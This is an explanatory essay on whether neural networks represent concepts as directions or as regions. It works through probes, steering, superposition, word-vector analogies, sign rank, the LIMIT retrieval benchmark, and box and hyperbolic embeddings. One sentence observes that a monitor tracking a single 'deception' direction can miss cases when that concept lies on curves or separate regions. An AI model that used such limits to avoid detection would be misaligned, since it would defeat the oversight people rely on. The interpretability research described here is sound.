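# Do linear directions suffice to represent meaning in neural networks? Points, directions, boxes and regions

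## Points, directions and regions

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. Training on examples sets the weights, the numbers that govern those steps. Between input and output, the network represents information about the input as lists of numbers, and interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those lists mean. Much of the field works from the linear representation hypothesis, which claims that a network stores a concept, such as being a dog or being in French, as a direction in the space of these lists. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all concepts, while the weak form covers only some. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

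Critics object that a direction by itself does not seem able to express that all dogs are animals, that some pets are dogs, or that no dog is a cat. They also point out that researchers have found concepts in trained models that lie on circles and curves. The rival proposal is to represent a concept as a region, a set of points with an inside and an outside. The dispute goes back to the word vectors of 2013, and most of it involves only school geometry.

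### How an input becomes a point

Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. Similarly, a list of *d* numbers specifies a point in a space of *d* dimensions. In working models, *d* is in the hundreds or thousands. The list also describes a vector, which is an arrow from the origin (the point where every number is zero) to that point.

A language model first cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned list of numbers for each one. That list is the token's embedding. The layers of the network then revise it. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer reads the current list, computes two corrections of the same length, and adds them on. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with *h* for the list and ℓ for the layer:

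h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention correction + MLP correction

The attention step brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. The word "bank" enters with the same embedding in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans, and these steps then move it to different points. The activation at a layer is the list of numbers the network holds there while it processes an input. Every input therefore has a series of points, one per layer, and a concept may have a simple shape at one layer and a complicated one at another.

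### From a direction to a half-space

The dot product of two lists *w* and *x* multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The dot product of *w* and *x* also equals the length of *w* times the length of *x* times the cosine of the angle between them. If *w* has length one, the dot product measures how far *x* extends along *w*. For example, the points (3, 4), (5, 0) and (4, −3) are all the same distance from the origin, but their dot products with *w* = (0.6, 0.8) are 5, 3 and 0. The first point lies along *w*, and the last is at a right angle to it. Networks compute dot products all the time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note that linear functions make up the vast majority of a network's computation, and they take this as a reason to expect concepts to appear as directions.

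A direction *w* gives each point *x* a score, w·x. Turning that score into a yes or no requires a threshold *t*, with the rule that *x* falls under the concept when w·x ≥ t. The points where w·x equals *t* form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. In the lecture notes *Linear Classification*, Grosse calls the set of all points on one side of this boundary a half-space. The direction determines the boundary's orientation, and the threshold determines its position. A half-space is itself a region, though a very large one, so the opposition between "directions" and "regions" is less clean than it sounds.

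### Reading, steering and taking apart

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes three senses in which researchers call a representation linear, each of which has a corresponding tool. In the first, a simple classifier can read the concept off the activation. In the second, pushing the activation along some direction changes the output accordingly. In the third, the whole activation is a sum of such directions.

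Researchers use linear probes to read information from a network's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016) compare these probes to thermometers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A researcher records activations at one layer for many labelled inputs, fits a direction and a threshold that predict the label, and tests the fit on held-out inputs. This does not change the network. A good score shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract the information, but not that later layers use it.

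Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the usual method, which is to average the activations for several true statements, subtract the average for similar false ones, and treat the difference as a direction for truthfulness. Adding a multiple of that vector to the activations should then shift the model's output.

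The third sense treats activations as sums of directions, but a space of *d* dimensions has only *d* directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the network uses many directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes a little interference between them. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in toy networks that had to compress five quantities into two numbers. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, it represented more than two, using directions that weren't all perpendicular, and a simple nonlinear step that set negative values to zero filtered out much of the resulting noise.

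A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to undo the packing. It converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions weighted by those numbers. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and large entries in the list, so that only a few directions are used at a time. Because the method assumes that activations are sums of directions, it will return a list of directions whatever shape the activations have. Its output alone therefore cannot show whether directions were the right units.

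### Concepts as sets of points

Once a concept is a set of points, the ordinary relations between sets become relations between concepts. Let A and B be two regions.

- Containment: every point of A is also a point of B, as with dogs and animals.
- Intersection: the points that A and B share, as with pets that are dogs. If there are none, A and B exclude each other.
- Union: the points that lie in A, in B, or in both, as with "cat or dog".
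- Complement: all the points outside A, as with "not a dog".

Psychology represented concepts as regions before machine learning did. In the conceptual spaces of the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, a property such as red is a region in a space of colours. Hierarchy needs no separate mechanism because, as *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains, the region for sky blue lies inside the region for blue.

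Gärdenfors also proposed that natural concepts are convex. A region is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it, meaning that for any *x* and *y* in the region and any *t* from 0 to 1, the point t·x + (1 − t)·y is also in the region. Discs, boxes and half-spaces are convex, while rings and crescents are not. Convexity would help a learner, since anything between two known examples of a concept would also be an example. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) describes how logical operations affect convexity. "And" preserves it, because a segment that stays inside both A and B stays inside their intersection. "Or" can destroy it, since the union of two separate discs is not convex. "Not" usually destroys it, although the complement of a half-space is another half-space and so remains convex. The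 complement of a disc is not convex, because it is a plane with a hole in it.

Convex regions can also be described using directions. Every convex region that includes its boundary is an intersection of half-spaces, each defined by a direction and a threshold, though it may take infinitely many. A box in *d* dimensions needs 2*d* of them, one for the lower limit and one for the upper limit in each dimension. Both sides of the dispute therefore need directions, and they disagree about whether one direction per concept is enough.

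A direction with a threshold is not enough to represent containment across the whole space. Suppose dogs occupy the half-space where w·x ≥ s and animals the half-space where v·x ≥ t. If *w* and *v* point in different directions, one can move so that the animal score v·x falls without limit while the dog score w·x never falls, and eventually reach a point that counts as a dog but not as an animal. So dogs can be contained in animals only if *w* and *v* point the same way, with the boundary for dogs further along. The same argument puts cats on that direction too. But two half-spaces that face the same way always nest, so either all dogs would be cats or all cats would be dogs.

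Defenders of directions can answer this argument by pointing out that activations do not fill the whole space. Suppose they stay inside a square in which both coordinates run from 0 to 1. Let animals be the points with x₁ ≥ 0.5, dogs those with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.8, and cats those with x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.8. Dogs and cats then occupy separate corners of the square, both within the animal region, although each concept has just one direction and one threshold. What a half-space can express therefore depends on where the activations lie, which we can find in a trained network only by measuring them.

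### What one could build and what training has built

The dispute involves two different questions, and evidence on one is often mistaken for evidence on the other. One is whether an engineer designing an embedding should represent a word as a point, a half-space or a box. The choice depends on which format can express the relations that matter and whether training can fit it to data, so mathematical arguments and benchmark scores are both relevant. Box embeddings, which store each concept as a box, came out of work on this question. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace them and several related designs to the view that standard embeddings are poorly suited to such relations.

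Nobody chose how a trained language model arranges its points. Training adjusted the weights to predict text, and researchers have to discover the arrangement that resulted. A proof that boxes can nest is not evidence that a language model contains boxes. Similarly, a probe that detects dogs with 99% accuracy would not show that its direction encodes anything about animals. Lee and colleagues further divide the empirical question into whether a network forms a linear representation of a concept and whether its later computation uses that representation.

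Tětková and colleagues tested whether the regions that networks assign to classes are convex. They took pairs of inputs that a network assigned to the same class, marked ten evenly spaced points on the segment between the two activations, fed those points through the remaining layers, and counted how many were still assigned to that class. They found that the regions were often approximately convex in models of images, audio, human movement, text and medical scans. This was guaranteed for the last layer, because a network that picks the class with the highest linear score divides its final space into intersections of half-spaces, which are always convex. Only the results for earlier layers are therefore evidence of what training produced.

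A monitor that tracks a single direction for a concept such as deception will miss cases if the concept occupies a curve or several separate regions. Steering also depends on the concept's shape. According to Goodfire, a steering vector works robustly where the underlying geometry is linear, and elsewhere it either has no effect or makes the model incoherent.

### Three objects on a line

Three shirts, small, medium and large, can be represented as points on a line at 1, 2 and 3, with the concept "medium" covering only the point at 2. A half-space on a line is everything above or below some threshold. Any half-space that includes 2 also includes either 1 or 3, so no single half-space isolates the medium shirt. The interval from 1.5 to 2.5 does, so the example so far favours regions. This interval is a one-dimensional box, the intersection of two half-spaces, "at least 1.5" and "at most 2.5".

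If each object gets a second coordinate equal to the square of its first, the objects move to (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which lie on a parabola instead of a straight line. An object's dot product with the vector (4, −1) is 4x − x², where x is its first coordinate.

| Object | x | x² | 4x − x² | At least 3.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 1 | 1 | 3 | no |
| medium | 2 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| large | 3 | 9 | 3 | no |

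One direction and one threshold now pick out the concept. The condition 4x − x² ≥ 3.5 holds for *x* between about 1.29 and 2.71, so the half-space in the plane corresponds to an interval on the original line. MIT's *Feature representation* (2022), a chapter of course notes, uses the same method with the separator x² − 1 and makes the general point that a linear boundary in the new space is a nonlinear boundary in the old one.

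Whether a concept is linear therefore depends on the space, and constructing a suitable space can require a nonlinear step, since no weighted sum of *x* yields x². Grosse illustrates this with "exclusive or", the rule that exactly one of two inputs is on. The positive cases (0, 1) and (1, 0) have their midpoint at (0.5, 0.5), and so do the negative cases (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each side of a flat boundary is convex, so a boundary separating the cases would need that point on both sides, which is impossible. If the product x₁x₂ is added as a third coordinate, the weights 1, 1 and −2 with a threshold of 0.5 classify all four cases correctly. Grosse acknowledges choosing the extra coordinate without a systematic method, and turns to multilayer networks to find such coordinates.

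Trained networks do learn transformations that make categories linearly separable. *Origami in N dimensions* (2022) describes classifiers as doing this by progressively folding the data into dimensions it did not previously occupy, much as the line above bent into a parabola. Alain and Bengio measured the effect in ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories. A linear probe on the input pixels got 99% of validation images wrong. The error was 94% after the first of the network's sixteen blocks, 62% after the eleventh and 31% after the last, with few increases along the way. The photographs and categories were the same throughout, so the improvement came from changes in how the network represented the images. Training directly favors linear separability only at the final layer, so the steady improvement in earlier layers is a by-product.

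A probe can also score well just because the space has many dimensions. In *d* dimensions, a flat boundary can split *d* + 1 points in general position into any two groups, even meaningless ones. A probe fitted to a thousand examples in two thousand dimensions will almost always classify those examples correctly, so only its score on unseen examples can count as evidence about the network.

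## Word vectors and what they could not express, 2013 to 2017

Word vectors gave the idea of meaningful directions its first wide audience. To make them, a program reads a large body of text and adjusts a list of a few hundred numbers for each word until the lists predict which words appear near one another. Words with similar uses end up close together. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues described a more surprising regularity in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). If one subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adds the vector for "woman", the nearest word to the result is "queen":

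v(king) − v(man) + v(woman) ≈ v(queen)

Rearranging gives v(queen) − v(king) ≈ v(woman) − v(man), so the step from king to queen is roughly the same as the step from man to woman. Such a step is called an offset, and it has a direction and a length.

### How far the offsets held

Mikolov and colleagues built a test set of such analogies. It has 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar, according to *Confusion2Vec* (2018). *Learning Word Representations from Relational Graphs* (2014) describes the scoring. Candidate words are ranked by the cosine of their angle to the computed point, and an answer gets credit only if the right word ranks first. The three words in the question are excluded, which makes the test easier than it looks. If the offset is short, the computed point stays close to "king", and "queen" may rank first merely because it is the closest word left.

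Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one analogy test. Its accuracy was below 30% on a larger test called BATS. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) introduced BATS in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* to find out which relations the analogy method could handle. ACL's *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)*, a page that collects results, lists one set of 300-dimensional vectors whose accuracy ranged from 9.1% in one category of relation to 61.0% in another.

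The method of solving analogies caused part of the failure. In a separate paper, Anna Gladkova and coauthors traced this to the quirks of individual words, which distort an offset taken from a single pair. Averaging the offset over several pairs improved accuracy, as did checking whether a candidate belonged to the right class of words, which raised accuracy by up to 30% for some relations. Low scores on BATS therefore don't show that the vectors lacked the information, because one pair of words was often a poor guide to it.

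Averaging would not make the offset work for category membership. Suppose a single offset *r* led from every kind of thing to the category above it. Then v(dog) + r and v(cat) + r would both equal v(mammal), so v(dog) and v(cat) would be the same point. And if *r* led from dog to mammal, from mammal to animal, and also directly from dog to animal, then *r* would have to equal 2*r*, so it would be zero. Real offsets hold only approximately, but the better the offset fits, the closer together v(dog) and v(cat) must be.

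### What a single point leaves out

Most systems compare two vectors by their dot product, cosine or distance. These measures are symmetric, meaning they give the same number whichever vector comes first. A system that accepts "a dog is an animal" because v(dog)·v(animal) is high enough must therefore also accept "an animal is a dog". Boratko, Zhang and colleagues note in *Capacity and Bias of Learned Geometric Embeddings for Directed Graphs* that symmetric scores can represent a link between two items in a graph, but not the link's direction.

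A point also has no breadth, so representing "animal" and "poodle" as single points does not show that "animal" covers far more. Drawing a ball of the same radius around each point, and counting everything inside it as falling under the concept, does not solve this because two balls of equal radius nest only if they coincide. Each concept needs at least one more number of its own, such as a radius or a threshold.

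There is also no obvious way to combine two points into the concept they share. People often average the vectors, but an average does not behave like an intersection. The things that are both dogs and animals are the dogs, whereas the average of v(dog) and v(animal) lies halfway between the two vectors. Nothing is both a dog and a cat, yet v(dog) and v(cat) still have an average. Averaging is better at pooling items, as in "apples and pears together", which is closer to a union. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that one can arrange *m* items so that, for every set of up to *k* of them, the set's members all score higher against its average than any other item does. The number of dimensions this takes grows no faster than k² log m.

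### When one half-space contains another

Giving each concept a direction and its own threshold makes it a half-space, which can contain points, unlike a direction alone. But one half-space can contain another only if both face the same way. Dogs and cats therefore cannot be disjoint half-spaces inside animals, because both would face the same way as animals and so overlap. In general, let A be the set of points where *w*·*x* ≥ *s* and B the set where *v*·*x* ≥ *t*, with *w* and *v* nonzero. Then A lies inside B exactly when *v* = λ*w* for some λ > 0 and *t* ≤ λ*s*.

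If the condition holds, every point of A has v·x = λ(w·x) ≥ λs ≥ t. If *v* and *w* lie on different lines, one can leave B without leaving A by moving along the part of *v* perpendicular to *w*, reversed:

u = −(v − ((v·w)/(w·w)) w)

Here w·u = 0 and v·u = −(u·u), so each step leaves w·x unchanged and lowers v·x. If v points opposite to w, taking u = w raises w·x and lowers v·x. If v and w point the same way but t is greater than λs, the boundary of A lies outside B.

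The proof depends on being able to move arbitrarily far, and the distance needed can be large. Let dogs be the points with x₁ ≥ 2, and let animals be the points whose component along a unit vector one degree from the first axis is at least 1. Starting at (2, 0) and moving at right angles to the first axis, one has to travel about 57 units to reach a dog that is not an animal. The violation does no harm if no input produces such a point.

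There are three ways to avoid the limits on points and half-spaces. The first gives every item two vectors, "out" for when it is the narrower term and "in" for when it is the broader. The score for "dogs are animals" is then out(dog)·in(animal), and the score for the reverse is out(animal)·in(dog), so the two scores can differ. Boratko and colleagues cite a proof that this format can represent any set of arrows between items, but it does not ensure that the arrows are consistent. For example, let out(dog) and in(mammal) both be (1, 0), and let out(mammal) and in(animal) both be (0, 1). Then "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are animals" each score 1, but "dogs are animals" scores 0.

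Intersections of half-spaces guarantee consistency. If animals are the points with x₁ ≥ 0, dogs can be the points with x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 1, and cats the points with x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ −1. Both regions lie inside animals and do not overlap. However, a concept now needs several directions, one for each distinction above it in the hierarchy.

The remaining option is to keep one half-space per concept and require containment only among points that occur. Many systems scale all their vectors to length one, so the vectors lie on a sphere. A half-space then contains a cap of the sphere, made up of every vector within some angle of the concept's direction, and a smaller cap can easily fit inside a larger one. Suppose the animal cap covers everything within 60 degrees of its direction, and the dog cap covers everything within 15 degrees of a direction 40 degrees away. Every dog vector is then within 55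 degrees of the animal direction, so the dog cap lies inside the animal cap. Cats can have a cap of the same size centered 40 degrees away on the other side. The proof above therefore does not apply to vectors of a fixed length.

### Sign rank: how many dimensions a table needs

If only a finite list of items matters, directions and thresholds need only reproduce a table of yes and no answers. Four animals placed along a parabola, like the shirts in the earlier example, show that two dimensions can be enough.

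| Item | x | x² | Dogs: 3x − x² ≥ 1.25 | Cats: 6x − x² ≥ 8.5 | Mammals: 4x − x² ≥ 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poodle | 1 | 1 | 2, yes | 5, no | 3, yes |
| beagle | 2 | 4 | 2, yes | 8, no | 4, yes |
| Siamese cat | 3 | 9 | 0, no | 9, yes | 3, yes |
| sparrow | 4 | 16 | −4, no | 8, no | 0, no |

Each category has one direction and one threshold in two dimensions. Dogs and cats exclude each other and both fall under mammals, although none of the directions are parallel. The same construction works for a taxonomy of any size, provided that any two categories either nest or do not overlap. The items are placed along a parabola in an order that makes each category an unbroken run, and a straight line can separate any such run from the other points. Containment fails for some points off the parabola, as the proof shows it must. For example, the point (−1, −5) counts as a dog, with a score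 of 2 on the dog direction, but not as a mammal, with a score of 1 on the mammal direction.

Sign rank measures how many dimensions a table requires. If +1 means yes and −1 means no, the sign rank is the smallest *d* for which every row and column can be given a list of *d* numbers so that the dot product of the row's list and the column's list is positive wherever the table has +1 and negative wherever it has −1. The threshold here is always zero. Allowing each row its own threshold saves at most one dimension, so the number of dimensions the table then needs is either its sign rank or one less. The table of animals has sign rank at most 3.

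Sign rank can be tiny even when a table looks complicated. If each row has at most *k* yeses, 2*k* dimensions and a threshold always suffice, however many rows and columns there are. To see why, place the items at different positions on a line. To pick out the ones at a₁ to a_k, use the expression

−(x − a₁)² (x − a₂)² … (x − a_k)²

The polynomial is zero at the chosen positions and negative at all the others, so a threshold just below zero separates them. Multiplying it out gives a weighted sum of x, x² and so on up to x²ᵏ, plus a constant that can go into the threshold. If every item has those 2*k* powers as its coordinates, then for each set of *k* items there is a half-space that contains exactly those items.

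Other tables need many more dimensions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) uses a function with a parameter *m* to build a family of tables, and the number of dimensions they need grows exponentially with *m*. One direction per concept is therefore always enough for a finite table, but some tables would need an impossibly large space.

### The LIMIT test

In 2025 a dispute about search engines brought sign rank to wider attention. In embedding-based retrieval, a model turns each document and each query into a vector, and the system returns the documents whose dot products with the query are highest. A query is a direction, and its answers are the documents in a half-space. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) correctly argued that for any fixed dimension there are tables of relevance that no such system can reproduce. But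 they were mainly interested in tables containing every possible set of *k* answers, whose sign rank depends only on *k*. They acknowledge this in an appendix to the current version, which relies instead on a bound that involves the margin.

The margin *m* is the gap between scores and threshold when all vectors have length one: every relevant document must score at least *m* above the threshold and every other document at least *m* below it. For *n* documents and all sets of *k*, the bound is

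d ≥ log(number of sets) / log(1 + 1/m)

The margin matters because computers store numbers with limited precision and encoders make small errors. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, derived a formula for the margin that the 2*k* + 1 construction guarantees. For pairs drawn from 50,000 documents, that margin is about 7 × 10⁻²¹, far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. The best possible margin for pairs is about 0.35. They also proved that the number of dimensions needed to reach the best margin is proportional to k log(n/k). For pairs from 50,000 documents with a margin of 0.35, the bound from Weller and colleagues requires only 16 dimensions. For sets of a hundred answers, k log(n/k) is about 620 before the constant factor, which is in the range of real systems, so dimension could become an obstacle for queries with many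 answers.

Weller and colleagues also tested the best case by leaving out the language model and using gradient descent to fit free query and document vectors to the table of all pairs. They added documents until the fit failed, which happened at 10 documents in 4 dimensions, 47 in 12 dimensions and 626 in 45 dimensions. By extrapolating the curve, they estimated that it would fail at about 500,000 documents in 512 dimensions and 250 million in 4,096. Since 5 dimensions are enough in principle for any number of documents, these figures describe what the training procedure could find. Bangachev and colleagues got the fit to work in far fewer dimensions by changing only the loss function.

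To test real models, Weller and colleagues created LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short profiles of invented people and the things they like. Each of its 1,000 queries is a question such as "Who likes quokkas?" and has exactly two right answers. All the answers come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 profiles. The scores below give the share of right answers that appear among the top 100 or top 2 results.

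| System | How it represents a text | Top 100 of 50,000 | Top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | one vector, 4,096 numbers | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini Embed | one vector, 3,072 numbers | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embed | one vector, 4,096 numbers | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 | keyword counts | 93.6% | 97.8% |

These results are poor for a task that only requires finding a word in a list. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 profiles along with the queries, answered every query correctly. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, the score of BM25, a keyword search method, fell by more than 89%, and it did worse than most of the single-vector models.

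Longer vectors scored higher, and Weller and colleagues took this as a sign that dimension was to blame for the low scores. However, their own free vectors solved the small version in 12 dimensions, and *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that 5 are enough when each query has two answers. S and colleagues attributed the low scores to the unfamiliar format, since few training texts are long lists of unrelated likes. When they trained models on part of LIMIT, the share of answers in the top 10 rose from about 1% to about 40%. Weller and colleagues had reached only 2.8% with similar training, but they had used newly written examples about different items. S and colleagues found that even after training, single-vector models scored far below models with one vector per token, which reached 98%.

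The most direct evidence comes from Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They kept the document vectors of 20 datasets fixed and searched, for each query, for any vector that would score the right documents above the rest. On almost every dataset, such vectors could recover at least 95% of the right documents, even when the document vectors came from a small model with 768 dimensions. But the query vectors that trained encoders produced rarely recovered more than 50%. On LIMIT, one model learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new queries.

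So the half-spaces existed, but the encoders failed to find them. This means the geometry did not cause the failures on LIMIT, but it doesn't show that the document vectors were well organised. As with probes, even unrelated points are easy to separate from the rest in a space with many dimensions. Wikum and colleagues also constructed an artificial task in which a small network could give every query a perfect vector, yet a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance. Training can therefore fail to find a set of concepts even when the format can represent them.

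### Clouds, curved space and cones

Between 2015 and 2018 several groups approached the problem from the other side and changed the format, so that containment would be part of the geometry. The philosophical case for regions was already there in Gärdenfors's thesis that natural concepts are convex. His account also shows how far points can go. Suppose each colour has a typical example, or prototype, and a shade belongs to the colour whose prototype is nearest. A point *x* is at least as close to prototype *p* as to prototype *q* when

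2(q − p)·x ≤ q·q − p·p

Under Euclidean distance, the points closer to one colour's prototype than to another's form a half-space. The region for each colour is an intersection of these half-spaces, so it is convex. A list of prototypes is therefore enough to define a region for every colour. But these regions divide the space among themselves, and none lies inside another. Prototypes alone can therefore separate red from blue, but they cannot place sky blue inside blue.

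Luke Vilnis and Andrew McCallum proposed in 2015 to represent each word as a Gaussian distribution, a cloud that is densest at its centre μ and thins out at a rate set by its spread σ. General words can have wide clouds and specific words narrow ones. To compare two clouds they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second distribution accounts for samples from the first. In one dimension it is

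KL(1 ‖ 2) = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / (2σ₂²) − ½

If "dog" has its centre at 0 and a spread of 1, and "animal" has its centre at 1 and a spread of 3, the divergence from dog to animal is 0.71 and the divergence from animal to dog is 3.40. Unlike a dot product, the divergence is asymmetric. It still measures containment only by degree, because a cloud has no edge and the divergence is zero only when the two clouds are identical. *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* (Vilnis, Li and colleagues, 2018) adds that a table of these divergences does not reliably yield a hierarchy. Drawing an arrow between each pair of words in the direction with the lower divergence can produce a loop.

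Maximilian Nickel and Douwe Kiela (2017) kept the points and curved the space. Their embeddings lie inside a ball of radius one, in which the distance between *u* and *v* is

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2|u − v|² / ((1 − |u|²)(1 − |v|²)))

Distances grow without limit towards the edge, which leaves room there for many specific concepts, with the general ones near the centre. Two points at radius 0.99 and at right angles are 9.9 units apart, while the route between them through the centre measures 10.6. The direct route is only 7% shorter, compared with 29% in flat space. The shortest path between two leaves of a tree also runs through a common ancestor, so this geometry, called hyperbolic space, suits trees. Boratko and colleagues note that it can represent any tree with arbitrarily low distortion, which flat space cannot do in any number of dimensions.

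This distance is still symmetric, so Nickel and Kiela let the distance from the centre decide which concept is broader. The score for *u* being the parent of *v* is

−(1 + α(|u| − |v|)) d(u, v)

where α sets the penalty for a parent that lies further out than its child. Boratko and colleagues found the score very sensitive to α, which makes training unstable. In their experiments, hyperbolic models did particularly well on trees but struggled with chains, in which dogs are mammals, mammals are animals, and dogs must therefore be animals.

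Order embeddings, which Ivan Vendrov and colleagues introduced in 2016, make containment exact. Every concept is a list of numbers that are zero or more, and *x* falls under *y* when each number in *x* is at least as large as its counterpart in *y*:

x is a kind of y if and only if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every i

Specific concepts have large coordinates, and the origin stands for the category that includes everything. If animal is (1, 1), dog is (3, 1) and cat is (1, 3), then dogs and cats are both animals because neither has a coordinate smaller than animal's. Neither is a kind of the other, because each has one coordinate smaller than the other's. The relation is transitive, since 5 ≥ 3 and 3 ≥ 1 imply 5 ≥ 1. Each point in effect stands for the region above and to the right of it, a cone with square corners that extends to infinity. That region is an intersection of half-spaces, one per dimension.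 Their directions are the same for all concepts and only the thresholds differ, so the half-spaces along each axis are parallel and can nest.

Training uses a penalty that measures how far a pair is from satisfying the rule:

E(x, y) = Σᵢ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ)²

The program pushes the penalty down to zero for true pairs and above a set minimum for false pairs. In the example, the penalty is 0 for "dogs are animals" and 4 for "animals are dogs". Vilnis and colleagues point out that, unlike with dot products, seeing a true pair again changes nothing once it satisfies the rule, so the program can work on the rest. The guarantee about chains holds only for penalties of exactly zero. Boratko and colleagues proved that accepting small violations as well can produce loops, even after discarding the weaker arrow between any two concepts.

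Octavian Ganea and colleagues combined the two ideas in 2018 with entailment cones in hyperbolic space. The cone of a concept *x* opens away from the centre of the ball, and the angle between its axis and its side is

ψ(x) = arcsin(K(1 − |x|²) / |x|)

where *K* is a constant. With *K* at 0.1, this angle is 29 degrees at radius 0.2, 9 degrees at radius 0.5 and about 1 degree at radius 0.9, so cones narrow as concepts become more specific. To test whether *y* falls under *x*, one computes the angle Ξ at *x* between the cone's axis and the shortest path to *y*:

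cos Ξ = ((x·y)(1 + |x|²) − |x|²(1 + |y|²)) / (|x| |x − y| √(1 + |x|²|y|² − 2x·y))

The penalty is max(0, Ξ − ψ(x)), which is zero when *y* lies in the cone. Two cones on opposite sides of the ball never meet, so this format can represent exclusion as well as containment. But the formula for ψ has no solution very close to the centre, so a concept there cannot have a cone.

### Why order embeddings cannot keep cats and dogs apart

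Any two cones in an order embedding overlap, because taking the larger of the two concepts' values in each coordinate gives a point that lies in both cones. If dog is at (3, 1) and cat is at (1, 3), the point (3, 3) lies in both, so the embedding leaves room for something that is both a dog and a cat. Moving the two concepts can't remove the overlap.

The problem becomes measurable when the cones stand for probabilities. In 2017 Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier gave each concept a probability that shrinks as its coordinates grow:

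p(x) = exp(−Σᵢ xᵢ)  and  p(x and y) = exp(−Σᵢ max(xᵢ, yᵢ))

The larger of two non-negative numbers is never greater than their sum, so the probability of both concepts together is never less than p(x) times p(y), the value it would have if they were independent. In the example, dog and cat each have a probability of e⁻⁴, about 1.8%. Learning that an animal is a cat raises the probability that it is a dog to e⁻², about 13.5%. At best, the model can treat two concepts as independent, which happens when no coordinate is above zero for both. Evidence that something is a plant can therefore never make it less likely to be a dog. Lai and Hockenmaier recognised this limitation.

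Vilnis and colleagues proved that changing the formula for probability does not help, as long as the formula treats each dimension separately. Any such formula maps a cone to a range from some value *a* to 1 in each dimension. Two ranges starting at *a* and *b* share a length of 1 − max(a, b), which is at least (1 − a)(1 − b), the product of their lengths. Multiplying over all the dimensions preserves the inequality. The overlap is too large because every range ends at 1. Vilnis and colleagues therefore proposed giving each concept its own upper limit in every dimension, which turns the cone into a box.

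## Box embeddings and how they are trained, 2018 to 2021

A box is the set of points whose coordinates lie between a lower and an upper limit in every dimension. Storing one takes two lists of *d* numbers, the lower corner *l* and the upper corner *u*. Box A lies inside box B if, in every dimension, A's lower limit is at least as high as B's and A's upper limit is no higher than B's. Because the limits are finite, every box has a finite volume, which Vilnis and colleagues used as a probability.

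### Volume, overlap and probability

The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths:

Vol(A) = (u₁ − l₁)(u₂ − l₂) … (u_d − l_d)

Where two boxes overlap, the part they share is also a box. In each dimension it runs from the larger of the two lower limits to the smaller of the two upper limits, so its length is

xᵢ = min(uᵢ(A), uᵢ(B)) − max(lᵢ(A), lᵢ(B))

If xᵢ is negative in even one dimension, there is a gap and the boxes have no point in common. The shared volume is therefore

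Vol(A ∩ B) = max(0, x₁) × max(0, x₂) × … × max(0, x_d)

The probability that something falls under A, given that it falls under B, is the share of B's volume that A covers:

P(A given B) = Vol(A ∩ B) / Vol(B)

Four concepts in two dimensions show how this works.

| Concept | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 100 |
| dog | 2 to 4 | 1 to 6 | 10 |
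| pet | 3 to 8 | 0 to 5 | 25 |
| cat | 5 to 7 | 2 to 7 | 10 |

The dog and pet boxes overlap in the rectangle from 3 to 4 by 1 to 5, which has a volume of 4. So P(pet given dog) is 4/10, or 0.4, while P(dog given pet) is 4/25, or 0.16. The dog box lies inside the animal box, so P(animal given dog) is 1, but P(dog given animal) is only 0.1. The dog box ends at 4 in the first coordinate and the cat box starts at 5, so P(dog given cat) is 0. The dog and cat boxes can therefore be disjoint inside the animal box while both overlap the pet box.

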